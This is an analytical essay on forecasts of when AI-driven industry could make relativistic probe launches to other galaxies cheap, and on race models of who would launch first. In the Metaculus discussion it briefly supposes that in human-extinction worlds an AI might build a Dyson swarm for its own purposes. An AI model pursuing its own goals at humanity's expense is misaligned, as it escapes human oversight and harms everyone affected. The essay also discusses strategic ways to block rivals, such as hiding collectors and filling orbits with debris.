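Readers in a comment thread on the blog Astral Codex Ten debated a forecast that gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. The forecaster gave only a 50% chance that AI would be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. If he is right about the delay, AI could be able to do most research long before it does that work.

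The most relevant test for the window is when a "self-sufficient AI population" might exist, a question Cotra discusses in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Even if every human died, these AI systems could run the power plants, mine the quartz, make the chips, and build the robots that keep everything going. In early 2026 she thought such a population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten.

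Cotra's test depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people kept running the power stations themselves, AI that could do the job might still fail the test. But she doubts that regulation, habit or physical limits would delay adoption inside the AI industry by more than a couple of years, because AI companies and chipmakers have strong reasons to automate quickly.

In an older estimate, the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, and a 40% chance by 2040. His estimate is quoted in *When we will have an AI capable of building a Dyson Sphere?*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold. The market's creator told a participant that the AI would need to command enough industry to build the sphere, not just draw up the plans.

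| Forecaster | What AI has to do | Forecast | Includes most physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | Pass tests of conversation, language, mathematics and game play | Median of September 2027 | No |
| Metaculus, general AI | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | Median of November 2030 | No |
| Forecaster quoted on Astral Codex Ten | Be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027 | No |
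| Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence | Maintain and expand its own industry without people | More likely than not by early 2036 | Yes |
| Christiano, quoted by Manifold | Be able to build a Dyson sphere | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Yes |

The window would probably be open by 2036 under Cotra's forecast, but more likely than not still closed in 2040 under Christiano's. The earlier dates in the table are mostly for AI that works at a computer.

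### Dates for swarms and probes

JordanStone thinks someone could start building a Dyson swarm between 2035 and 2060, depending mainly on when transformative AI arrives. If construction took as long as he expects, the swarm would be complete between about 2055 and 2120. He also writes in the same essay that competition for the Sun's energy could begin within 5 to 20 years, which allows for a start before 2035. An actor could launch probes long before the swarm was complete, since even a tiny part of it would supply enough energy.

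Olson expects the first launch late this century, on a different basis. He thinks the biggest breakthroughs still to come are self-replicating machines and artificial life, and he takes flying insects as proof that small machines can find resources and reproduce. He argues that the probes could be cheap and unreliable because only a few would need to survive. He expects small, secretive groups to launch them "two or three generations hence", with technology that has become widely available.

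Olson does not calculate how long the breakthroughs would take. He also believes that advanced AI makes little difference to whether anyone would want to launch. He may be right, but AI could still make launches possible sooner. His forecast is therefore closer to a guess about a world with ordinary progress than to an estimate of the window's length.

In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *In what year will human civilization build a Dyson Sphere?* gave a 4% chance that one would be built before 2050, 12% for 2050–2074, 9% for 2075–2099, and 59% for "never". To count, the structure must capture at least 1% of the Sun's output, and three independent space agencies must confirm it. This threshold is about five times the power one actor would need for cheap launches to every galaxy within range of a fission probe, so launches could become cheap many years before a structure meets it. The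 market is also very small, and traders have little reason to correct a price when they might wait decades for a payout in play money.

A Metaculus question by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will a Dyson swarm be under construction?*, covers a much shorter period, the five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The forecast was 1% in December 2024, with 37 forecasters, and had fallen to 0.3% by November 2025, with 46.

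Much depends on what counts as construction. If a company turned an asteroid into a few solar panels, people might not agree that it had started a swarm. The timing is also tight, because the question closes on 1 January 2036. If general AI arrived on the median forecast date, the five years would end less than two months before then. If it arrived after the end of 2030, they would run past the closing date.

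The question is one of 33 in Metaculus' *Five Years After AGI* (2024), a series that by default excludes worlds where AGI causes human extinction. In some of those worlds, AI might build a swarm for its own purposes. In a separate forecast, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI, about three times the chance they gave to a swarm being under construction. If AI built a swarm in a third of the extinction cases, the overall chance of a swarm would roughly double.

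### Why the forecasts differ so much from the growth models

The gap is clearest in forecasts of economic growth. In late October 2026, the median forecast among 35 Metaculus forecasters was that the world economy would be growing 7.4% a year five years after AGI. At that rate the economy would double in just under ten years, whereas Binder's models give doubling times from 1.4 years down to weeks. If energy use also grew 7.4% a year, it would take more than 80 years to reach 350 times its present level, which is enough for one cheap launch.

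The energy forecasts are higher but still modest. By November 2025, 28 people had answered Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity's energy consumption?* (2024). Their median forecast was 422,000 terawatt-hours a year, about 2.4 times what the world uses now. An early copy, with 19 forecasters, had a median of 425,000. Growth at that pace would reach the level needed for a cheap launch in about 33 years.

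These two forecasts don't fit together well. Five years of 7.4% growth would make the economy 43% larger, while energy use would grow by about 140%, even though energy use normally grows more slowly than the economy. Different people answered the two questions at different times, and the site doesn't require their answers to be consistent. The length of the window would be 33 years if calculated from one forecast and 80 from the other.

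Metaculus users expected about 40% of Americans to have jobs five years after AGI, compared with about 60% today. They apparently expect AI to replace many workers without the economy growing at anything close to Binder's rates.

Forecasts may be lower partly because Binder calculates what is possible, while forecasters have to allow for wars, regulation, shortages and owners who would rather consume than invest. The growth model could therefore be correct even if the forecasts are low.

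Binder's fastest rates also have a different starting point, since they assume plenty of robots. If AGI arrived before good robots did, much of the five years might pass before industry sped up. If transformative AI arrived in 2030, JordanStone's earliest start for a swarm would be five years later, so most of his range would fall outside the period in the Metaculus question.

Economic growth may also be the wrong measure. Epoch AI notes that measured growth could even fall while machines took over all work and physical output grew enormously. A forecaster who expected this could reasonably give a low number for growth and a high one for new technology.

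None of these explanations removes the conflict with Cotra, who thinks near-light-speed spacecraft are likely within a year or two of AI taking over invention. Metaculus users gave only a 0.8% chance that, within five years of AGI, another spacecraft would overtake Voyager 1 as the most distant from Earth. Voyager 1 is about a light-day away, so a craft travelling at half the speed of light would pass it within a few days. To pass it in five years, a craft would need an average speed of around 200 kilometres per second, less than a thousandth of the speed of light. The gap between the forecasts is probably too large to be explained by people inventing a fast spacecraft but not launching it.

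It is hard to say how far to trust a forecast as small as 0.3%, which may mean little more than "very unlikely". The series offers no prize money, and Metaculus warns that its community has less of a track record over such long periods. The forecast fell from 1% to 0.3% as only nine more forecasters joined. In the early energy forecast, users also gave a 0.4% chance that energy use would rise above 100 million terawatt-hours and a 0.5% chance that it would fall below 50,000, less than a third of today's level.

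Scoring can't do much to improve these forecasts. If no swarm is under construction after five years, a forecast of 0.3% will score only slightly better than one of 3%. To tell which was better calibrated, we would need about a hundred independent questions of the same kind. Around three of those events should happen if 3% is right, and most likely none if 0.3% is right. But AGI arrives only once, and the 33 questions in the series all depend on how that goes, so one surprise could make many of the forecasts wrong together.

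## What models of a launch race show

The forecasts concern when someone could launch. Researchers use models of a launch race to estimate how much a head start would be worth. If it is worth little, people might still have time to agree on rules after one reckless group launches.

Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, studies two groups that start from the same place at the same time. Each wants to settle as much of the universe as possible, and each has mature technology, including the ability to turn mass entirely into energy. Sandberg assumes that whoever reaches a target first keeps it, because the owner could destroy the target's resources rather than surrender them, so an invader would use more resources than it gained.

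### Why the richer group arrives first

Suppose a group has resources of mass R. It makes a share f of them into probes and converts the rest into energy for the launch, which gives it (1 − f)Rc² to spend. Accelerating the probes takes (γ − 1)fRc², where γ is the relativistic factor. Setting the two equal gives γ = 1/f, and the speed is then

v = c·√(1 − f²)

A group that turns half its mass into probes can launch them at 87% of the speed of light. If it turns only a tenth into probes, they can reach 99.5%.

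If one group has twice the resources of the other and both send equal numbers of identical probes to the same galaxies, the richer group can use twice as much mass and energy to launch each probe, so its probes' γ is twice as large. If the poorer group's probes travel at 87% of the speed of light, the richer group's travel at 97% and reach Andromeda about 305,000 years earlier. With only 1% more resources, the richer group's probes would arrive about 9,400 years earlier.

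The formula leaves out the fuel for braking, which Sandberg treats separately. With Armstrong and Sandberg's fission rocket, most of the extra energy would go into carrying that fuel, so doubling the energy behind a probe would raise its speed only from 50% of the speed of light to about 51.8%. The faster probe would still reach Andromeda about 170,000 years earlier, so the richer group would have an advantage even without perfect engines.

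The poorer group could try sending fewer, faster probes to a handful of galaxies. If the richer group sees this, it can do the same and win those galaxies too, though it may have to give up some others at first. The poorer group therefore has good reason to hide its plans or choose its targets at random.

### What a head start is worth

If a probe leaves now at speed v₁ for a target at distance L, it arrives after L/v₁. A faster probe that leaves after a delay d, at speed v₂, arrives after d + L/v₂. The later probe wins if

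L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

The delay is in years when distances are in light-years and speeds are fractions of the speed of light. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light-years away, so a probe at 80% of the speed of light can leave up to about 1.9 million years after one at 50% and still arrive first (2.5 million × (2 − 1.25)). The table gives the longest delay for several cases.

| Destination | First probe at 0.5c, pursuer at 0.8c | First probe at 0.8c, pursuer at 0.99c | First probe at 0.99c, pursuer at 0.999c |
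|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest star, 4.2 light-years | 3 years | 1 year | 14 days |
| A star 1,000 light-years away | 750 years | 240 years | 9 years |
| Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years | 1.9 million years | 600,000 years | 23,000 years |

By the same arithmetic, travellers might never leave, because they keep expecting a faster ship to overtake them. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called this the incentive trap. He showed that the total time spent waiting and travelling has a minimum. For Barnard's Star, about six light-years away, that minimum is 712 years from 2006 if speeds grow 1.4% a year, according to Heller (2017), in *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*. A ship that leaves at the best time arrives before ships that leave at any other time, as Kennedy (2013) points out in *The Wait Calculation*.

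Heller found much faster growth in the historical record. From an 1804 steam locomotive to Voyager 1, top speeds doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, waiting would no longer lead to an earlier arrival once a trip took less than about 22 years, the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2.

No trip to another galaxy will ever take less than 22 years, so the trap is much stronger for intergalactic launches. A probe that travels close to the speed of light would reach Andromeda sooner by leaving a year later if the delay added more than about 120 metres per second to its speed. An actor whose energy supply doubled every year would gain more than that from each year of waiting until the probe's Lorentz factor (γ) was almost 1,000, but radiation would probably destroy a probe at a much lower γ.

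The wait could still be short by human standards. With an ideal braking rocket, going from half the speed of light to a γ of 10 takes between nine and ten doublings of energy. At one doubling a year, an actor would reach this useful limit within a decade.

Kennedy assumed steady growth and, in a passage quoted by Centauri Dreams, argued that travellers shouldn't delay in the hope of a breakthrough, because a discovery in one field is unlikely to change the overall growth rate. Transformative AI would speed up progress in nearly every field at once, so people who expected it soon would have a stronger reason to wait than his calculation suggests. Once progress had levelled off, they would have much less reason to wait than it suggests.

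The astronomer Graeme Smith comes to a similar view about contact between civilizations. In *On the first probe to transit between two interstellar civilizations* (2022), he writes that the first probe to arrive is unlikely to be one of the earliest launched.

### Overtaking a rogue launch

If a small group ignores everyone else and sends a fission probe to Andromeda at half the speed of light, the others have 1.9 million years to launch a fusion probe at 80% of the speed of light and still arrive first. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, the fusion probe needs less than twice as much energy as the fission probe, so the main obstacle is inventing the better engine.

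A faster rogue is harder to beat. If it left at 99% of the speed of light, a pursuer at 99.9% with Armstrong and Sandberg's antimatter rocket would need about 27 times as much energy for the same payload. That is fewer than five doublings, so even an industry that doubled once a century could supply that energy within the 23,000 years the pursuer has.

An early rogue launch to another galaxy is therefore less final than it looks, but only if a stronger actor is still able and willing to overtake it. Willingness may be the harder condition to meet, because the pursuer has to send a self-replicating probe of its own, and nobody can recall that probe either unless the pursuer keeps some way to control it. If people hadn't yet agreed on what such probes may do, a successful pursuit would settle the question in the pursuer's favour without their agreement.

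A pursuer that reaches a galaxy first may also fail to claim all of it. Andromeda is about 150,000 light-years across. A pursuer at 99.9% of the speed of light that left on the same day as a rogue at 99% would arrive 23,000 years ahead, so its copies could spread no more than 23,000 light-years from where it landed by the time the rogue arrived. The rogue would still find plenty of unclaimed stars. To prevent this, the pursuer would have to land many probes throughout the galaxy. Against the slower rogue in the fission example, one probe might be enough, since copies moving at 80% of the speed of light could cross the galaxy in about 190,000 years.

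If the stronger actor needed nine years to build up its energy supply, it would lose the race to the nearest star in every case in the table, while its chances of reaching Andromeda first would hardly change. A rogue that settled the nearest star could then build a swarm there and use the star's whole output to launch probes at other galaxies, so the actor left behind might no longer be the stronger one. For an actor that wants to be able to overtake a rival later, a small probe bound for a nearby star may therefore be more dangerous than one bound for another galaxy.

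### What defeats the pursuer

A later probe can overtake an earlier one only if it is faster, and probes will eventually reach a maximum speed. Dust sets one limit. Sandberg estimates the energy needed to break every chemical bond in a probe. By his formula, a 2.5-microgram grain could do this to a one-kilogram probe travelling at 63% of the speed of light, or to a five-kilogram probe at about 91%. Heavier probes can therefore go faster, so extra resources remain useful for a while.

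The thin gas between the stars also limits a probe's speed, because at these speeds the gas hits the probe like a beam of protons. Sandberg calculates that a cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of 12.2, while a cylinder one metre long and one square centimetre across could go up to a γ of 96. Both speeds are above 99.6% of the speed of light, but the cylinder would reach Andromeda 8,300 years sooner, so a rival with a better-shaped probe could still catch up.

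Once both sides have the best engines that physics allows, the probe that leaves first arrives first, unless something destroys it on the way. Sandberg expects the race to become a gamble then, in which groups might launch probes that will probably fail, hoping that their rivals' probes fail too. The richer group could keep the safe targets and leave its rival with the risky ones. A rogue launch would be hardest to reverse if it came late, from a group with these engines, because no later probe could overtake it.

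Secrecy would protect a rogue launch only until someone else had a complete Dyson swarm, because before then a pursuer would have to know where to look. Sandberg thinks an early, stealthy launch may suit the weaker group. An actor with a complete swarm could send fusion probes to every galaxy in range, and it would have plenty of time to do so if the rogue travelled at half the speed of light. To overtake the rogue, it would have to settle every galaxy the rogue might have chosen.

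The expansion of space can put a target permanently out of reach. Light leaving now can reach galaxies up to 16.5 billion light-years away, according to a figure from the philosopher Toby Ord reported by the space publication Supercluster. Each year of delay reduces that distance by only about one light-year, so a pursuer that waits a few thousand years loses almost none of its range. Its speed matters far more. *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* (2022) shows that for a slow probe that coasts all the way, the launch speed determines the greatest distance it can ever cover. Such a probe needs a speed of about 3,000 kilometres per second, or 1% of the speed of light, to ever get beyond the Virgo cluster of galaxies.

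A probe can travel farther if it stops along the way. In a calculation by Stuart Armstrong for Sandberg, a probe launched once at half the speed of light can travel 1.24 billion parsecs. If it stops every billion years to gather material and accelerate again, it can travel 2.31 billion parsecs, about as far as a probe at 80% of the speed of light that never stops. A group that settled galaxies along its route could therefore get beyond the range of a faster pursuer that never stopped. The pursuer could make stops too, so this only works with a large head start.

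The order of launches matters more in *Outrunning the law*, an earlier paper by Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015). They expect that groups wanting to escape the control of others in space will either flee at a significant fraction of the speed of light or expand as widely as they can. A powerful group could also expand first, to leave the others nowhere to go. They conclude that the final shape of society in space may depend on who expands first and under what circumstances. In Sandberg's race, the richer group wins whatever the other does, because both start together and neither can hide. If either condition failed, the order of departure would matter again.

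### Gathering resources first

A weaker group may be able to overtake a stronger one by gathering more resources before heading for the target. In Sandberg's example, the target is 200 light-years away. Group 1 has 80% of a solar system's resources and flies straight there at 83% of the speed of light, which takes 240 years. Group 2 can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so a direct flight would take it 361 years. But if it first spreads to nearby stars and then uses all the resources it has gathered for a single flight to the target, it can arrive in 214 years.

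Group 2 has to gather resources for more than seven years to have enough energy to win, but for less than 40, or Group 1 will be too far ahead. The seven-year minimum is too low because Sandberg spreads the resources evenly through space, at 0.004 solar systems per cubic light-year. In seven years at 55% of the speed of light, Group 2 would travel only 3.9 light-years, which is not far enough to reach the nearest star.

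The example also assumes that Group 2 can immediately use whatever it finds. Sandberg warns that a long delay could ruin the strategy, and he and Armstrong had earlier estimated a delay of about 40 years. Group 2 would then lose, because it would need almost eight years to reach the nearest star, 40 to make use of it and at least 200 for the dash, or 248 in all. Over 2.5 million light-years, the extra 48 years would make almost no difference, so gathering resources first works much better for reaching galaxies than for reaching stars.

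Group 1 loses only because of what Sandberg calls a major strategic mistake. It could have sent faster probes to the same nearby stars, claimed them, and then gone on to the target. Two sensible groups starting from Earth would both begin with the nearest resources, which are in the solar system, so the race to other galaxies could be largely over before either group launched a probe toward one.

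### Whether competition burns up the prize

The economist Robin Hanson worried more about what a race would leave behind than about who would win it. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models settlers who move from one "oasis", such as a star, to the next. Nobody can enforce ownership of an empty oasis, so it goes to whoever lands first. The settlers differ in what they want, and after many generations the settlers at the front are those who gave up everything else for speed.

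Hanson finds that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the probes launched from each oasis survives to settle another. If more survived, some settlers could leave earlier or take greater risks, and they would pull ahead of the rest. The frontier therefore speeds up until losses during travel between stars cancel the growth at each star. He compares the result to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The settlers waste whatever supports quick growth but may leave much other matter untouched, because using it would take too long.

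In the model, settlers also do better to stay at home while their industry is growing fast, because another year there adds more probes than they lose by leaving later. Hanson infers that our descendants shouldn't leave the solar system in earnest until growth there begins to slow. This holds for a constant risk of loss per unit of distance, and only if the earliest settlers behave roughly like those at the frontier. If he is right, an industrial explosion could postpone the main wave of launches until industry ran short of sunlight or material, even though a single launch had become cheap long before.

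Sandberg replies that this selection would have little effect in a race between galaxies. Hanson's settlers make many short hops, while Armstrong and Sandberg's probes go directly from the solar system to each galaxy and so pass through few generations. Extra energy also stops helping once the probes approach their speed limit. Even for a γ of 100 million, far beyond what he thinks a probe could survive, a group would need to gather resources from a region only 464 times as wide as for a γ of 2.

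His figures imply that one solar system's mass could send about 54,000 tonnes of probes to each of some 10^22 stars in the reachable universe, at a γ of 3.7. The report gives a number ten times lower, but its inputs multiply to 54,000 tonnes. A race that used up the whole solar system would be a disaster for anyone living here, but it would consume a negligible part of the resources at stake.

He allows an exception for groups that have reached the speed limit and launch extra probes for a small chance of a large gain. In a standard contest model, two equal rivals win in proportion to the resources they spend. Each spends a quarter of the prize's value, so half the value is lost. Rivals with one solar system between them don't have enough resources to spend that much on a universe. Later rivals who each held thousands of galaxies would have enough when they competed for the next thousand.

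Much of the disagreement therefore depends on the number of hops. Hanson's argument is stronger if dust or weak engines force probes to stop often, because the most reckless settlers then have many chances to take over the frontier. They have few if probes can cross most of the reachable universe in one flight. Hanson left coordination between colonies to later work. *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008) argues that how descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate "during a crucial era".

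Although Sandberg is optimistic about waste, he also warns that losses could be enormous if groups have bad rules, or none, when they lose contact. Using resources too early, rather than saving them until the universe is much colder, could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30.

### Safe claims and finished technology

In the models, the first arrival is decisive because nobody can profitably attack a settled galaxy. Settlers can threaten to destroy everything if attacked, but as Sandberg notes, this deters only an invader who wants the resources. It wouldn't deter a force sent to stop a settlement from mistreating its inhabitants, since that force might prefer destruction to letting the mistreatment continue. If late arrivals can intervene this way, a rogue launch is even less final than the waiting rule suggests. But a rogue that wanted only to destroy wouldn't mind arriving second either,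 so overtaking it would protect people only if the defenders could also stop it.

The assumption of mature technology matters just as much. In the years after transformative AI, actors would still be inventing their engines and would get their energy from sunlight rather than from converting mass. A poorer group with a fusion rocket could then beat a richer one that had only fission.

Sandberg suggests that rational competitors might all wait until their technology is mature, which would leave a period when many could launch but none did. Weaker groups would have the least reason to wait, since they would lose a race between mature rivals. Early launches are therefore most likely to be slow ones by weaker groups. A stronger group could overtake them on the way to another galaxy, but perhaps not on the way to the nearest star.

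## How soon many actors could launch

One actor will be able to launch before the rest, and the others may follow within months, after decades, or never. In the race models, by contrast, all rivals can launch from the start.

The energy needed for a launch gives a rough measure of the gap. Launching the two fission probes that Armstrong and Sandberg would send to a galaxy takes as much energy as the world now uses in a little over three years. In an economy a thousand times larger, it would take about 0.3% of one year's energy use.

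But nobody controls the whole economy. An actor can launch using 1% of its yearly energy supply only once that supply is about 350 times what the entire world uses now. An actor with a small share of the world's energy therefore has to wait until the total supply has grown well beyond that. The table shows how long this takes if every actor's supply grows at the same rate.

| Actor's share of the world's energy | World energy use needed, compared with today | Doublings from today | Wait after the 25% actor, if energy doubles every year | Same wait, if energy doubles every month |
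|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,400 times | 10.5 | none | none |
| 10% | 3,500 times | 11.8 | 1.3 years | 1.3 months |
| 1% | 35,000 times | 15.1 | 4.6 years | 4.6 months |
| 0.1% | 350,000 times | 18.4 | 8 years | 8 months |
| One person's equal share among 8 billion | 2.8 trillion times | 41.3 | 31 years | 2.6 years |

A complete Dyson swarm would supply enough energy even for the last row. If everyone alive had an equal share of the swarm, each person could launch to another galaxy using about 0.4% of the energy their share produces in a year.

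The waits between actors depend only on how their shares compare, not on how much energy a launch takes. *Specific Impulse and the Fuel Component of the Probe's Mass* argues that the efficiency of the braking rocket may determine whether anyone can settle space at all. Halving the exhaust speed would make a launch take about a million times more energy, which would delay every date by 20 doublings but leave the waits unchanged. The energy needed per launch also limits how many actors the Sun can supply. A complete swarm could support cheap launches by about 20 billion actors with Armstrong and Sandberg's probe, 20,000 with the slower exhaust, and 1,200 with a 500-tonne replicator, which is still too many to settle the matter by direct bargaining.

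A strongly motivated actor could launch before a larger one. An actor with 1% of the world's energy that saved a full year's supply for one launch could go two doublings of the energy supply before an actor with 25% could launch using only a small share of its yearly energy. The first launch may therefore come from a mid-sized power, or a group within one, that cares about it far more than the largest powers do.

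Most of this growth has to happen in space. The first row of the table already requires about a seventh of the sunlight that falls on Earth, and the 1% row requires three and a half times the total. Smaller actors need energy collected off the planet to launch cheaply, so anyone who could keep them out of space could also keep them from launching.

### The launcher and the replicator

Launching to one galaxy would need only a small part of a swarm, so the energy could be ready well before the launchers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a launcher wastes half its power. If that half became heat in the track, firing one 35-tonne probe would put nearly 5 × 10^20 joules into it. To keep the coils from warming by more than 200 degrees, the track would need about five trillion tonnes of metal, whatever its length. That is over 300 times the raw material needed for the collectors. A launcher that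 wasted only 1% would still need about 55 billion tonnes, and superconducting coils would tolerate much less warming.

Nobody has designed such a launcher, and a cooling system might make it far lighter. But if the heavy estimate is right, each actor that builds its own would have to double its industry about eight more times after its energy supply was ready.

Actors might not have to build their own launchers. Most satellite owners today don't own a rocket. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) counts tens of thousands of private space startups and notes that the companies leading the expansion into space no longer just carry out government missions as contractors. If the owner of the first relativistic launcher sold launches to others, many actors could gain access almost at once; otherwise, they would have to wait for a second launcher.

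An actor with a replicator, by contrast, doesn't need a large share of the world economy. In the Mercury model, one square kilometre of solar panels grows into the energy supply for a cheap launch in 15 years with a five-year processing lag, or 17 months with a three-month lag. Starting with a thousandth of that area, 1,000 square metres, adds only ten doublings, which take seven years at the longer lag and eight months at the shorter. A small company could own panels of that size. If it also had a working design and an asteroid that nobody else was using, it could launch after waiting for the panels to multiply.

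### Three chances to take control

JordanStone thinks one actor may take control before many actors can launch to other galaxies. He divides the competition into three stages. An actor could first gain control of the Earth through the most powerful AI or through self-replicating machines. If nobody does, an actor could gain control of the Sun's energy through a Dyson swarm. If that doesn't happen either, the competition moves on to the galaxy. He guesses, without using a model, that the contest on Earth settles about 70% of the long-term future and the contest for the Sun about 30%, which leaves almost nothing for the galaxy.

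He gives the galaxy so little weight because of a contest he imagines around 2040. One actor sends a craft to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, to build a swarm there, while another builds a swarm around the Sun. The first actor has no swarm to power its launch, so it relies on lasers near the Earth to push the craft and perhaps to slow it on arrival. The second actor, by then the stronger power in the solar system, can block the beam so that the craft flies past Alpha Centauri.

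This works against a craft that depends on a laser. But a fission probe can slow itself down, and a coilgun would finish accelerating it in about five hours at 1,000 times Earth's gravity. To stop that probe, the rival would have to destroy the coilgun before it fired.

JordanStone's case for the Sun rests on exponential growth. In his model, a small head start gives the first mover five times its rival's energy after about 36 years. With the doubling time of eight and a half months implied by Armstrong and Sandberg's inputs, a head start of about 20 months gives the same ratio. He also calculates that the first mover's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years and 150 times after five. If the first mover had started with $500 million, a rival that noticed four years later would have to invest $40 billion to catch up. Doubling every eight and a half months gives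 about 50 times the original area after four years and 130 times after five, so his figures are reasonable for a slow processing lag.

His energy figure is less reliable. He writes that 0.1% of a swarm would generate 700 million times as much energy as Earth. If he means the energy people use and the collectors turn a third of the sunlight into useful power, the correct figure is more than six billion times.

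The $40 billion is also what a rival would have to spend to catch up immediately. A rival that starts four years late with the same $500 million will reach each level of energy four years late, including the level needed for a cheap launch. A head start alone therefore delays a rival's launch only by the length of the head start. To delay rivals longer, the first mover has to take what they need or attack them.

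JordanStone expects it to do so. He suggests lasers and missiles, though he admits it is unclear exactly how the attack would work, and he notes that an actor could build closer to the Sun and shade everyone else's collectors. Shading would come too late to prevent a launch. Collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster, so they can't stay in front of a rival's collectors farther out, and an inner swarm that covers 1% of the sky blocks only about 1% of the rival's light. A rival could have enough power to launch years before the swarm covered most of the sky.

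Being first to invest may also be worth less than it seems. New Space Economy's *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (2023) summarizes a report on space warfare by RAND, a US research organisation. It distinguishes being first to invest in a capability, to reveal it, to manoeuvre and to use it. The advantage of investing first can fade as rivals adapt, and it should be measured against what would have happened if the first mover had waited. By that standard, JordanStone's first mover gains most if it turns its investment into a usable weapon before anyone responds.

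### Whether rivals would let a gap open

A commenter under JordanStone's essay agrees that a one-year gap would be decisive, and concludes that no such gap will occur. The commenter reasons that anyone who can build self-replicating industry in space can also build it on Earth, so every actor with the technology will already be growing as fast as it can. The commenter compares waiting a year to the United States choosing not to grow for a century.

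JordanStone answers that a weaker actor could still get ahead by focusing on space while the leaders concentrated on Earth. It might already own mines and factories in space, or spend a share of its wealth there that others would consider reckless. Its rivals might be too busy trying to survive to respond.

The commenter's argument is convincing for actors who have the same technology and are watching each other. Two equal powers could then launch within months of each other, but the window would stay open because they could still bargain. It would close once smaller actors could launch too, and the argument doesn't cover smaller actors who lack the technology. Judging by the table, if they did have it, an actor with 1% would be less than five doublings behind one with 25%.

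Davidson doubts that the contest for the Sun adds much. In a reply to JordanStone, he guesses that there is so much room for growth on Earth that one actor could dominate without leaving it. He sets out the reasoning in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which assumes that an automated economy grows faster as it gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

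Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace. Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio between two economies would stay the same, but here the larger one pulls further ahead.

Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output and share nothing. When the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown about threefold, and the larger produces 98% of world output. The larger bloc then produces 60 times as much as the whole world does today. Earth could support that if energy use grew in proportion, since Binder's solar panels could supply about 300 times today's energy. On these assumptions, Davidson is right that the contest could be over before anyone builds a swarm.

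However, the same equation gives a short gap between launches. If the larger bloc's first doubling takes a year, it has 350 times the world's present output after about two years. The smaller bloc's output is then only slightly above the world's present output, but it reaches the 350-fold level about a year later. These figures are not forecasts, because the equation eventually makes growth infinitely fast. Still, an actor can fall far behind economically and be able to launch only a year after the leader, unless the leader uses that year to stop it.

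Davidson's argument applies only to an actor with more than half of world output, because other actors could otherwise trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

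Such a bloc might not stay together. If 51 people out of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. Davidson thinks a shared ideology or binding promises could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent a split by force.

Davidson also considers whether one company could overtake the rest of the world. In his example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of machines and buildings and has nine months before a competitor catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its stock every month, since nine doublings of $1 trillion make $512 trillion. Davidson would bet against this right after human-level AI arrives, when he expects doublings to take about a year. He later added that it becomes more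 plausible if AI has already improved itself much further.

Space matters in his account mainly because it can make a lead permanent. Once progress levels off, others will catch up with an economy that is ahead only in technology. But if the leader has taken the solar system's resources by then, the others will have nothing left to grow with. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of those resources, or only 60%. If it took only 60%, the others would keep enough sunlight for billions of cheap launches.

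### Hiding the work

A first mover would keep its lead longer if nobody noticed its swarm of solar collectors. JordanStone suggests that it could work on the far side of the Sun, turn the thin collectors edge-on to the Earth, or claim that they only powered an asteroid-mining business. He is only about 20% sure that anyone could hide a swarm, and doubts that it would stay hidden for long.

A collector has to face the Sun to get full power, so keeping it edge-on to the Earth as both move along their orbits loses part of the light, and nearly all of it when the Sun, the Earth and the collector are almost in line. Staying edge-on also hides the sheet from only one direction. A few telescopes elsewhere in the solar system would see both the sheets and the mines behind the Sun.

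Another reader objects that the secrecy would fail much earlier. Hardly any of the technology exists, and the small groups working on its parts are short of money. Developing the rest quickly would take a joint research programme larger than Apollo, and nobody could keep that secret. The objection is strong if people do the research but weaker if AI does it inside a few data centres, although somebody would still have to test the machines.

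An actor willing to launch less often would have a smaller area of solar collectors to hide. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, the collectors for a cheap launch would cover about two million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. An actor that needed only one launch in ten years could use about 2,000 square kilometres, if it could store the energy. The launcher would be much harder to hide, because it might be as long as the distance from the Sun to Saturn. The preparations could stay secret for some time, but rivals would probably see the launcher before it fired.

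### Keeping rivals on the ground

Smaller actors need energy from space, so a first mover could hold them back by making it impossible to leave Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) examines one way to do this, in which an actor sends out a craft that can build up an industry by itself, then fills low orbits with millimetre-sized debris.

A rocket's chance of getting through the debris falls exponentially with the amount of debris. If a rocket would hit ten fatal pieces on average, about 15,000 rockets would have to set off for a 50% chance that at least one got through. Forethought says an average of ten hits would require 6,000 tonnes of debris, but its formula gives about 60,000 tonnes, or 400 flights of a rocket that carries 150 tonnes. The calculation assumes that every hit is fatal, and Forethought expects the amount actually needed to be 10 to 1,000 times larger.

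The plan has other weaknesses. Launch sites are hard to hide and easy to sabotage, and launching hundreds of loads of grit would take long enough for the rest of the world to react. Rivals could rush their own craft into space before the grit blocked the way, and those craft would only have to delay the first mover, not match it. Rockets could also carry thin outer shields, like those on the International Space Station, to break up small particles before they reach the rocket's wall.

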